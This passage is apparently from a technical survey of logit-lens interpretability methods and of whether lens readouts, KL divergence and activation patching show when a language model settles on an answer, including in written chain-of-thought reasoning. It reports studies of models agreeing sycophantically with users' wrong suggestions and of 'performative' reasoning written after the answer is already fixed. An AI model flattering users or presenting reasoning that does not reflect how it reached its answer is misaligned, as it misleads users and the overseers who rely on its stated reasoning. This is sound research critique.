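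The J-lens did worse in an informal replication on GPT-2. On 60 prompts, it ranked the model's own next token lower than the plain lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the J-lens to be the worst predictor of the next token. But the J-lens also did worse than the plain lens at predicting the next five tokens in the text, which is a bigger problem because it is supposed to pick up effects on later output.

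Refitting the J-lens on 150 passages instead of 30 hardly changed the result, and in Claude it beat both other lenses with as few as 10, so the small number of passages probably doesn't explain the J-lens's poor result here. The choice of which positions to average over mattered far more. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the plain lens was still far ahead. (The Qwen replication also left out the first few tokens, because their hidden states were unusually large.) The GPT-2 test included no prompts with known intermediate concepts, so it didn't test the J-lens on the task where it does best. The result is still a good reason not to use a J-lens to find out when a small model settles on its next token.

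The J-lens also adds more in some models than in others. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares models that reuse some of their layers, using the prompt "Think of a specific sport, but don't say its name." In the middle of one model, the J-lens gives the unspoken sport a probability of 0.54, while the plain lens gives punctuation fragments at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the plain lens already shows the right word weakly, and the J-lens only makes it more prominent. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, uses the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). The J-lens ranks "season" and "summer" near the top in layers where the plain lens ranks them outside the top 998.

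### R-lens and J++ lens

Gurnee and colleagues left open why the J-lens shows so little in the first third of the network. Either there are no concepts there for it to read, or the method fails at that depth. The Alignment Forum post *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues for the second explanation. The derivatives have to pass back through dozens of layers to get from the end of the network to an early layer, and errors may accumulate on the way.

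The R-lens changes three rules of this backward calculation. Doubling a hidden state makes no difference after normalisation, so the true derivative in that direction is zero. The R-lens treats the normalisation divisor as a fixed number, which preserves the contribution from that direction. It also treats as fixed the factor by which the feedforward part's activation function scales its input. Where the feedforward part multiplies two numbers g and u, ordinary derivatives attribute the whole product to each, for a total of 2gu, while the R-lens attributes half the product to each.

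In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, these changes make "Japan" appear at the word "sushi" at layer 2 instead of layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", "against" ranks first at layer 4, while the J-lens never shows it there. The R-lens recovered concepts more often than the J-lens in all but the smallest models tested, and its lead grew with model size up to the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In nearly every model, removing R-lens directions from the hidden state also reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing J-lens directions did.

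This is good evidence that the J-lens misses things in early layers. It is less clear whether those layers contain intermediate steps of reasoning or just words that the model associates with the current one. For example, "Japan" at "sushi" could be either. The number of bands also depends partly on the lens. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the R-lens directions form two or three groups of similar layers, compared with four or five for the J-lens. Because the R-lens deliberately departs from the true derivatives, its readouts no longer represent an average effect on the output.

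The J-lens gives equal weight to every source position, so positions with very noisy derivatives add noise to the average. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*, which addresses this problem. The J++ lens sorts the hidden states at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard clusters that give poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens's rules and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it recovers intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor, but they present the work as preliminary.

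Filtering is harmless for someone reading a list of words, but in a KL curve, removing a token that the model goes on to predict makes KL(final || layer) infinite unless the calculation treats that token separately.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried to extend the J-lens to words of more than one token. Their template lens has a direction for each of about 12,700 words. To find it, they have Claude write passages that lead up to the word, average the hidden states just before the word would appear, and work out what distinguishes them from the states before other words. On two-step questions whose intermediate concept was "photosynthesis" or another long word, the template lens did about as well as on short ones, while the J-lens did much worse. But the template lens sometimes gave the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Both of these lenses learn which words follow which states,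 and they have little else in common, so this supports the view that such learning makes a lens give the answer too early.

*The logit lens zoo* (mischief, November 2026) is a guide to the variants of the logit lens. It loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's internal state into output that people can more or less understand and that may reflect the workspace. It also recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for such lenses. Reflecting the workspace is a different goal from nostalgebraist's original one, which was to see the model's prediction form. A lens that does well at the new goal may be poor at finding the layer where the model settles on an answer.

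A readable workspace also doesn't have to contain what determines the answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares runs in which Llama-3.1-8B adopts a value shown to it in an arithmetic problem with runs in which it doesn't. The J-lens gave relevant-looking words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead". But exchanging the part of the hidden state made up of J-lens directions left the model adopting the value 45 to 47% of the time, even with 200 directions. Exchanging only the remainder reduced this to zero, the same as exchanging the whole hidden state. At least in this test, then, the cause of the model's choice lay outside the directions the J-lens reads. When the hidden state was divided using features learned by a separate network, both parts had a substantial influence.

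## Does a small divergence show that the model has decided?

If KL(final || layer) drops below 0.1 nats at layer 20 of a 28-layer model and stays there, one might say that the model has decided on its answer by layer 20. This could mean that the answer is readable at layer 20, so that it can be decoded from the state there, or that it is stable, so that the later layers leave it unchanged. It could also be a causal claim that the model gives this answer because of the state at layer 20 and would have given another if that state had been different. Or "decided" could have something like its everyday meaning, that the model weighed several candidate answers against each other and chose one.

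KL divergence is direct evidence only of whether the answer is readable and stable. A low value at layer 20 means the readout there is close to the model's output, so the answer is readable at that layer unless the lens gives nearly the same readout for every text. If the divergence also stays low at every later layer, the readout is stable. The hidden state can still change a lot in directions that barely affect the token scores.

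Two models can have identical KL curves and still respond differently to an intervention. Suppose the toy model's state is already (6, 2), which decodes to "Paris", before the last layer. In one version of the model, the last layer adds nothing. In another, it retrieves the answer again from the word "France" and adds whatever is needed to bring the state to (6, 2). In a normal run that is (0, 0), so both versions have the same states and a divergence of zero, and we can tell them apart only by intervening. If we change the state before the last layer to (2, 6), which decodes to "Rome", the first version answers "Rome", but the second adds (4, −4) and still answers "Paris".

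Showing that the model weighs candidates against each other requires still more evidence. The model must represent more than one candidate in a single run, and changing the support for one must affect which one the model outputs. A readout with 0.6 on one token and 0.3 on another is not enough, because softmax spreads probability over the vocabulary however the model computed its scores.

### Right answers that later layers overturn

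In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) describe the classic case of middle layers doing better than the output. They gave models up to 40 solved examples of a classification task before each question. In the misleading version, every example's label was wrong in a consistent way, such as "positive" and "negative" being swapped throughout. They tested 11 models on 14 datasets and decoded the answer at every layer.

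In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect examples. After what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With incorrect examples, the full model averaged 37.4% accuracy, but stopping after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%.

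Stopping after layer 16 is the same calculation as the logit lens, so this result is not an independent check on the lens. Removing only part of the later layers is more informative. Accuracy was 47.6% when only the attention parts after layer 16 were set to zero, compared with 38.0% when only the feedforward parts were. The later layers therefore reduced accuracy mostly through attention, which can copy labels from the examples.

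Each attention part consists of several heads, which fetch information separately. Halawi and colleagues used a toy dataset to find the five heads in GPT-J that attended most strongly to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the question. Removing these heads closed, on average, 38.9% of the gap between the model's accuracy when given correct examples and its accuracy when given incorrect ones, and barely reduced accuracy when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap.

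The middle layers' accuracy is easy to overstate. Stopping early raised GPT-J's score to 47.7%, still well below the 65.5% it reached with correct examples. In the same comparison, stopping at the layers chosen for the other two models raised scores by 2.7 points for GPT-2 XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

When a middle layer favours the right label but the final output is wrong, KL(final || layer) is high until the answer changes, so the settling layer is correctly late. But the divergence would be just as high if the earlier readout were meaningless, so detecting that the middle layer favoured the right label requires tracking that label across layers.

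Belrose and colleagues later found the same pattern with the tuned lens in other models, including BLOOM 560M. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports a sharper reversal. The prompts gave eight examples, all labeled "cat", followed by a question that described a dog. Six models got at most 12% of these questions right. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the lens ranked "dog" above "cat" about 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

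The control casts doubt on this. When the examples had a balanced mix of labels, the lens again ranked "dog" above the alternative about 100% of the time in the middle layers, but only 49% at the end, roughly what guessing would give. All the scored questions described dogs, so a layer that ranked "dog" higher regardless of the text would also score 100%. Decoding the same layers on descriptions of cats would show whether they distinguish the two animals.

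*When Context Misleads* (2026) searched the later layers of Qwen3-4B for individual neurons that became more active when misleading examples were added and that directly favoured the answer those examples implied. The strongest candidates were mostly in the last three layers. This fits the late reversal in GPT-J, but the search did not cover earlier layers, and the paper does not rule out a role for them.

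### Counting letters

Datta and colleagues make a similar claim about questions like how many times "p" occurs in "apple". They tested models on 10,000 prompts, split equally among those whose correct answer was 1, 2 or 3. Most models were right only about a third of the time. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", while Llama 3.2 3B gave the three answers about equally often.

Linear probes did much better. From the state at the word's last token, they recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, on words that were not in the probes' training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The logit lens showed the models moving away from the correct count near the end of the network. On about 100 wrong answers per model, Datta and colleagues tracked the probability gap between the model's answer and the correct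 one. In Qwen, the second-to-last layer's feedforward part widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, then the last layer's attention part widened it by about 9 and its feedforward part by about 8. In Llama, almost all of the change, about 7.5 points, came from the last feedforward part.

Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The probes show that the states contain enough information to count the letters, but not that the model has counted them. Each probe learned to count one particular letter. If a state contains the spelling of "apple", a probe for "p" might add up the p's itself, much as Billa's probe learned some geography.

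The lens evidence also doesn't show that the correct answer was ever ahead. The difference in probability can widen without that, for example if the readout for "1", "2" and "3" changes from an even split to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The sample also contained only wrong answers, so the model's answer had to finish ahead of the correct one. Running the same analysis on words where the correct count is 1 would help to show whether the last layers suppress the right answer or promote "1" regardless of the question. For Qwen, the second explanation seems at least as likely.

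In tasks like this, even a threshold of 0.1 nats can miss a change of answer. If a layer's readout for "1", "2" and "3" is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and the final distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the top answer changes from "2" to "1", but the divergence is only 0.09 nats. A divergence below the threshold guarantees matching top answers only when the final distribution gives its top answer a probability of about 0.72 or more.

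### Copying a state from another prompt

The standard causal test is activation patching, which Lincroft and colleagues used in their example about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A researcher runs a source prompt and stores its hidden states, then runs a target prompt that has a different answer. During the target run, the researcher replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the stored one and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If the output changes to the source's answer, the copied state was sufficient to cause that answer in this context.

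Results are often partial, so researchers use a score. Let Δ be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the target's answer. The share of the difference that the copy transfers is

(Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

If Δ is 4 in the source run, −2 in the target run and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. A score of 0 means copying the state had no effect, and 1 means it transferred the full difference.

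In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used this score to study why models agree with a user's mistakes. They chose multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user suggested a wrong option. They applied the logit lens to the last token and kept only the four answer letters. Each letter's probability stayed near 0.25 through layer 16, then the probability of the user's suggestion rose sharply.

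Patching showed an effect at an earlier layer. Copying the last token's state from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. A control experiment left out the user's opinion and instead swapped the labels of two options, so that the correct answer moved from D to B, for example. Patching between the runs with the original and swapped labels had almost no effect before layer 17. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to hold the user's suggestion but not yet an answer. Removing a small set of early heads that carry the suggestion greatly reduced agreement with wrong opinions and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In two other models, the signal was spread across more heads.

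At layer 13, part of the cause of the outcome was already in the state, in a form that the unembedding could not decode, much like the word "plasma" in nostalgebraist's GPT-2 example. A high KL divergence there would therefore not mean that the outcome was still undecided. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), an earlier study of the same problem, used KL divergence to choose where to patch. It compared prompts with and without the user's opinion, rather than a layer with the final output, and replaced the state at the layer where the two prompts differed most.

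A word can also be readable at a position without having the expected effect there. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The J-lens showed "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the last token. They then swapped the J-lens directions for two states, such as Texas and California. Doing this at the city's name made the model give the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, and a similar test with countries succeeded in 98%. At the last token, the swap worked in at most 8% of pairs for states and 22% for countries.

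The experiment shows that the model works out the capital mainly from the information at "Dallas". Zahedi and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the model does not use the state's name at the last token, because on the Dallas question the exchange changed the output from "Austin" to "California".

They also copied whole hidden states from the same question about Oakland. Copying the state at the city's name changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. At the last token, the reverse was true. So by layer 25, the information that determines the answer had moved to the last token. But on the Dallas question, "Austin" did not become the J-lens's top word there until layer 31, six layers later.

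### Adding and removing directions

A smaller intervention changes only the part of the state that represents the candidate answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with

h′ = h − α (h · d) d

where d is the answer token's row of the unembedding, scaled to length 1. With α = 1, this removes the component of the state that points towards the answer. In the toy model, removing "Paris" from (6, 2) leaves (0, 2), which decodes to "Rome".

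Li and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. The model's answer switched between right and wrong in up to 55% of cases. But each configuration had only 20 or 60 questions, and any strength above 1 reverses the component instead of just removing it. With α = 3, the toy state becomes (−12, 2), which pushes the model strongly away from "Paris".

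Even at strength 1, the result is hard to interpret. Each layer adds to the state it receives, so a change at layer 20 also reaches the unembedding directly and can lower the answer's logit even if no later layer uses that part of the state. A useful control is to remove the same amount along a random direction and along the direction of another plausible answer.

Adding a direction can also force an answer many layers before the model would normally have one, so its success at an early layer is not evidence that the model settles there. Zahedi and colleagues added the unembedding row of a chosen word to the state at the last token, scaled to the same length as that state. Starting at layers 6 to 8, depending on the task, this made the model give the chosen word at least 90% of the time. In the task about capitals, however, information about the country did not finish moving to the later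 tokens until about layer 21.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports the opposite outcome. It tracked words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" through the layers of Qwen 2.5 7B on 144 hazard cases, of which the model had recognised 65 and missed 79. It then tried to correct the model using the average difference between the states for recognised and missed cases. It concludes that such methods could not correct the errors, even though the internal representations were nearly perfect. The information may have been readable without being used, but one average direction may also have been too crude a correction.

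Copying attention outputs and removing heads can also give different results. In Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of three layers from a run with correctly labelled examples into the run where every label was "cat". The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the control run. Just four heads transferred 87.6% of the difference. But setting important heads to zero left the probability of "dog" near zero and made the control run worse. The copied outputs were enough to change the answer, but the original heads were not necessary for the mistake, possibly because other heads could have the same effect.

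### What would confirm or refute a settling layer

Suppose the KL curve places the settling layer at layer ℓ, and someone claims that the state there also determines the answer. Each of the tests can support this claim or count against it:

| Intervention at or after layer ℓ | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last token's state from a prompt with another answer | The model gives the other prompt's answer | The original answer remains |
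| Copy the states at all earlier tokens instead | The original answer remains | The answer changes |
| Skip some later layers, or only their attention parts | The original answer remains | The answer changes |
| Remove the answer's direction | The answer changes, but not when the control directions are removed | The answer remains, or the controls have the same effect |

The first two tests are most useful together. Copying the last token's state at the last layer always gives the other prompt's answer, because only the final normalisation and unembedding remain. Together, the tests show how much earlier copying works and whether the earlier tokens still affect the answer from that layer on. If skipping layers changes the answer, that is weaker evidence against the claim, because the remaining layers get states they never received in training.

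Rana's study of forbidden words shows why a readout's position in the network is not enough to tell whether the model has decided. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to answer questions in one word without using the most natural answer, for example to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". In the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until the last six layers, 22 to 27, whether or not the model went on to use the word. Rana then looked at prompts where the model had at least an 80% chance of using the word without the instruction. When the model failed to avoid the word, the instruction had lowered its final probability only from 0.94 to 0.86. When the model succeeded, the instruction had lowered it from 0.93 to 0.22, but the probability still peaked at around layer 25 before falling.

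To test what caused the difference, Rana took 125 successes and 125 failures and replaced the state at the answer position with the state from the run without the instruction. Up to layer 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. In the successes, the change was at most 0.07 at layers 24 and 25, 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Layer 27 is the last layer, so replacing the state there replaces the output, and 0.38 is the instruction's entire effect. When Rana replaced the state at layer 25, the last two layers restored more than four fifths of the suppression, presumably by reading the instruction again from earlier tokens. So even a low divergence at layer 25 would not have shown that the state there determined the answer.

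In the failures, by contrast, replacing the state lowered the forbidden word's probability by about 0.15 at layer 24, about as much as at the end. The instruction had on average made the word more likely in these cases, and its effect was already complete by layer 24. The sample deliberately included many prompts where the word was unlikely to begin with, which is where the instruction most often backfired. Part of the split between successes and failures in the final layers is unavoidable, since a failure is by definition a case where the forbidden word ends up as the most likely word.

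There may be no single layer that passes every test. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) measured when a model began to favour one of two possible answers, using 30 items. The median layer was 4.5 for the difference between the answers in the logit lens, 11 for a shift along one internal direction, and 15 for an attention-only version of that measure. A claim that a model settles at a particular layer therefore needs to include the test used.

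### Whether the model weighed alternatives

The best candidate for weighing comes from Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. Unlike Halawi and colleagues, they used tasks that a model can solve only by inferring a rule from the examples. In one, the model has to work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. When they made a single example follow a different rule, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points across models and tasks. In the arithmetic task, 81% of the answers that Qwen3-4B changed from right to wrong followed the bad example's rule.

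Linear probes found both rules in the early and middle layers. The logit lens showed neither rule until the late layers, where both gained probability. At one layer near the end, it gave the correct rule a probability of 0.52 and the other 0.30, compared with 0.62 and zero when all the examples agreed. This looks like competition between the rules, but if these numbers are averages over prompts, they could also come from a mixture of runs that each favoured only one rule. Plotting both probabilities for individual runs would distinguish the two explanations.

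Jiao and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible. Some heads in the early and middle layers attended too much to examples in certain positions, and some late heads supported the correct rule less when one example was wrong. Masking a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. Masking the earlier group also reduced the later group's support for the wrong rule. Changing a cause of the support for one candidate therefore affected the outcome, which is the kind of evidence needed to claim that the model weighs candidates.

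It is still unclear whether "weighing" is the right word. Rana's decomposition of the last layer gives an example of such a competition. In failures, the feedforward part added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit and attention subtracted 0.8. In successes, the feedforward part added 9.7 and attention subtracted 1.2. If adding up such contributions counts as weighing, then almost every prediction involves it. Weighing in a stricter sense would require some part of the model to represent the candidates as alternatives and compare them, and none of these experiments tests for that.

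### Depth is not a series of moments

Someone could object that the question is confused, because layers are not moments of thought. A model normally runs all its layers for every token, whether or not its answer has settled by layer 20. We can also calculate a settling layer even if the model never detects that its answer has settled.

The objection is right about the everyday meaning of "decided", but the settling layer is still meaningful. "Settled at layer 20" means that the prediction becomes stable at that layer. This can be true even if no choice happens there, just as a sum can reach its final value before someone has finished adding a row of zeros. The layers do run in order, but the claim is only about what the remaining layers change. A stable readout has a practical use in systems that stop at an early layer to save computation, though the system's stopping rule ends the calculation.

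The distribution can stop changing without favoring a single answer. If the readout gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each from layer 10 to the end, the divergence from the final distribution is zero at all of those layers. When the model samples its output, only the random draw after the last layer chooses between the two tokens.

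## Can the lens show when an answer settles during written reasoning?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can run to thousands of tokens, and a model may settle on its answer long before stating it. Finding when it settles therefore requires checking different positions in the text as well as different layers.

The usual KL score can't show when the answer settles during written reasoning, because the final distribution at each position predicts only the next token. Suppose a model will eventually answer "C" to a multiple-choice question and has just written "Let me check the second". The next token is probably "option", and the KL score shows only when that word settles. The score could be the same whether or not the model already favours C.

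One alternative is to track the answer token by reading the lens's probability or rank for "C" at positions where "C" isn't the next word. Another is to force an answer by cutting the reasoning short, appending something like "The answer is", and reading the model's probabilities for the options. The answer is then the next token, so the model's ordinary output gives these probabilities without the lens.

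### From readings to a settling step

Both methods involve splitting the reasoning into steps, usually sentences or paragraphs, and recording which candidate answer scores highest at the end of each step. The answer settles at the first step whose top candidate stays on top at every later step. If the top candidates after steps 1 to 6 are B, C, B, C, C and C, the answer settles at step 4.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, write the leader after step i as A_i, with A_0 for the answer before any reasoning, and define the last switch as

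t* = max { i : A_i ≠ A_(i+1) }

In the example, t* is 3, and the answer settles one step later. *Drop the Act* (2026) instead uses the first step at which a forced answer is correct. If C is the correct answer, that is step 2, even though the model later returns to B.

Brief reversals like this are common. Datta and colleagues found an average of 2.0 per multiple-choice question and 3.4 per numerical question with Qwen3-4B. They smooth out these reversals by accepting a new answer only after it has led for k steps in a row. This rule can also erase a real change near the end. With k = 3, the sequence B, B, B, B, C counts as B throughout, even though the model answers C.

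### The study of performative reasoning

The May 2026 study by Li and colleagues is the largest attempt to find when answers settle using the logit lens. It covers nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: one Llama, one Gemma, four Qwen models and three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The seven benchmarks test mathematics, symbolic logic, planning on a graph, general knowledge, putting objects in order, tracking objects as people swap them, and graduate-level science.

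Li and colleagues apply the lens at the end of each step and count the model as committed if the correct answer's token has a probability above 0.3. They also check whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far. Their agreement score is the share of steps where both tests give the same result. It averaged 61.9% and varied more between benchmarks than between models. For Qwen2.5-32B, for example, agreement was 4.4% on the graph-planning benchmark ProsQA and 89.7% on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro.

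Li and colleagues then sorted the mismatches using five overlapping detectors. Of about 168,000 detections, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", where the two tests give different results and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02. They conclude that in the typical mismatch, the model has already settled on its answer and goes on writing plausible reasoning.

The 58.0% is not an estimate of how much reasoning follows an early commitment, because the definition of a confabulated step doesn't require the model to be committed. A step also counts as confabulated if the text has stated the answer and the lens stays near zero. This seems to happen often. An estimated 85.4% of confabulated steps come from responses where the lens did not reach the answer at least two steps before the text. On MMLU-Pro the figure is 99.4%, and the average timing gap there is negative, which by the study's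 definition means that the text reached the answer first, although Li and colleagues interpret it the other way round.

In one of the paper's own examples, the lens detects the answer late. Qwen2.5-14B derives a minimum of 16 from an inequality, but at the end of that step the lens gives the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rises to 1.00 only at the next step, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16."

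The lens can also make an answer look settled too early. On one ProsQA problem, the answer's probability was above 0.8 from the first step, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model then wrote more than 30 further steps. ProsQA uses made-up words, and when Li and colleagues removed the answer token's direction on another problem, the model wrote "impu" for "impus" and "wumpu" for "wumpus". The token they tracked on that second problem was apparently a fragment shared by several names, so a high probability for it wouldn't show which name the model favoured. A shared fragment would also help explain how the lens could find the answer after one step on a benchmark where the models' accuracy without written reasoning was near zero.

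### Is the lens a conservative estimator?

Li and colleagues checked the lens against Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue, so that the output reveals what the state contains. Across 8,864 steps from three models, the methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at final layers. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found the answer. The lens alone found it in 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at final layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is a conservative estimator, which may miss a commitment but almost never indicates one that isn't there.

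The figures for the middle layers would look the same if the lens had never found an answer at all:

| Share of steps | Both find the answer | Neither does | Only Patchscopes | Only the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful lens that misses some cases | 40.0% | 35.6% | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| A lens that never finds the answer | 0.0% | 75.6% | 24.4% | 0.0% |

Both rows give 75.6% agreement. Li and colleagues report only the agreement and disagreement rates, not how often each method found the answer, so their figures can't distinguish between the rows. The second row is plausible, since the plain lens found no answers until the late layers in Billa's tests. At the final layers, the lens found an answer that Patchscopes failed to confirm in 1.5% of steps, or about 130. That would be only 3% of the lens's findings if it found an answer in half of all steps, but half of them if it found one in 3%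 of steps.

Patchscopes is also an imperfect standard. The model keeps computing after the copy, so it may work out an answer that the original state didn't yet contain. Some of the cases the lens "missed" may therefore not have been commitments.

Even if a lens's only error is failing to detect some settled answers, its agreement score with the text can be too high or too low. Such scores are therefore not guaranteed to be lower bounds, though Li and colleagues describe theirs that way. Suppose a response has ten steps, the model settles at step 4 and the text states the answer at step 8. A perfect lens disagrees with the text at steps 4 to 7, for an agreement of 60%. A lens that detects the answer only from step 6 gives 80%, which understates the gap. If the model instead settles at step 8, a perfect lens gives 100%, but a lens that never detects the answer gives 70%, which indicates a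 gap that doesn't exist.

Their other check compares the plain lens with tuned lenses trained on 30 questions. The plain and tuned lenses gave the same yes-or-no result on at least 99.2% of steps in each of four combinations of model and benchmark. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that assuming a linear readout does no harm, but the tuned lens is linear too. The high agreement could again come mostly from steps where neither lens detects the answer.

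### Forced answers and trained probes

Methods that don't depend on the unembedding also find early answers, though how early depends heavily on the questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with attention probes, which are trained to predict the model's final answer by combining the hidden states of all the tokens so far. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the largest single rise in confidence. Zahedi and colleagues used the logit lens, but only on the tokens before the reasoning begins.

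| Source | Model | Method | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zahedi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B-it | Logit lens | Before any reasoning for 89% of one-fact questions, 53% of serial ones, 39% of two-fact ones and 7% of ordering puzzles |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Forced answers | Never changes on 59% of multiple-choice and 19% of numerical questions |
| Scalena and colleagues | gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | Forced answers | Often after 13 to 23% of the reasoning |
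| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Forced answers | After 43 to 68% of the reasoning |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Attention probe | At least 90% confidence throughout on 215 of 522 general-knowledge questions; a gradual rise on graduate-level science |

Zahedi and colleagues have the best evidence that the plain lens can work for this purpose. They counted an answer as readable if it ranked first at any layer of any token before the reasoning, so it had many chances to rank first by luck. A plausible wrong answer had the same chances but ranked first on at most 5% of questions outside the ordering puzzles. On those puzzles, the wrong answer ranked first on 16 to 20% of questions, more often than the right one, so the model probably works them out in the written reasoning. The sample contains only questions the model answered correctly.

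The lens may be less reliable in the middle of a long text. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, while attention probes worked well. A model can keep its answer at a few earlier tokens and retrieve it when needed, so the state at the end of an arbitrary step may not contain the answer. A low lens reading at that point is therefore weak evidence that the model has no answer yet.

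Boppana and colleagues find that question difficulty matters most, whereas Scalena and colleagues find that model family has a stronger effect. They may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues dropped every response where the model was already right without reasoning, which removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues saw the earliest answers.

A model forced to answer always gives some answer, so an early match with its eventual answer may be chance. With four options, a blind guess matches a quarter of the time. Forced answers also don't show changes in the probabilities that leave the top option the same. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes keep reasoning in the answer after researchers insert the marker that ends the reasoning. Reading the option probabilities immediately avoids this, but researchers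 who let the model generate a longer answer may credit an early step with reasoning the model did afterwards.

### An answer or just the next word?

An answer token can also be readable simply because the model is about to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on hidden states from Qwen3.5-4B as it reasoned about synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. The probes identified the final answer at chance level (18%) sixteen tokens before it first appeared in the conclusion. Their accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

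They then looked at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, in responses where it had not yet named the right one. A probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. In an exploratory test, they replaced the state at such a position with one from just before a different candidate. The next candidate changed accordingly in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%.

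Han and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, using a probe that reads all the tokens so far. The final answer was much easier to recover than the next option letter, and the probe could recover it even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, the task, the positions and the probe all differed, so Han and colleagues can't say which difference reversed the result.

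With the logit lens, it is especially easy to mistake a prediction of the next token for a sign of the eventual answer. Li and colleagues' commitment rule doesn't specify a layer, and at the last layer a probability of 0.3 for the answer token means only that the model has a 30% chance of writing it next. An easy and useful check is to compare the reading with the final distribution at the same position. If "C" has a probability of 0.6 at a middle layer and almost none in the final distribution, the model is unlikely to write it next, so the reading is more likely to reflect the eventual answer.

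### What the rest of the text may be doing

On questions where Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed, Datta and colleagues report that an average of 760 tokens followed the last change. (This seems to be the smoothed figure; the unsmoothed averages for their four tasks come to about 550.) Much of this text is redundant for getting the answer alone. Boppana and colleagues found that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once their probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on general-knowledge questions and kept 97% of the accuracy.

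Some of the later text may still be checking the answer. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so it looks like padding in a record of forced answers. Li and colleagues argue against this explanation by pointing out that the favoured answer never changed during 1,704 confabulated steps. But they had selected those steps because the answer's probability hardly moved, so the steps could not have included a check that overturned the answer.

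Checks sometimes overturn a confident answer. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 works on a question about Python, and the probe reaches 90% confidence in the option that fits Python 2. At step 38 the model considers how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switch to another option. A 90% threshold would have dated the commitment too early, and only the finished response shows the error. *TERMINATOR* (2026), a method for stopping reasoning early, likewise acknowledges that on harder problems a model may need the text after an answer first appears to correct itself.

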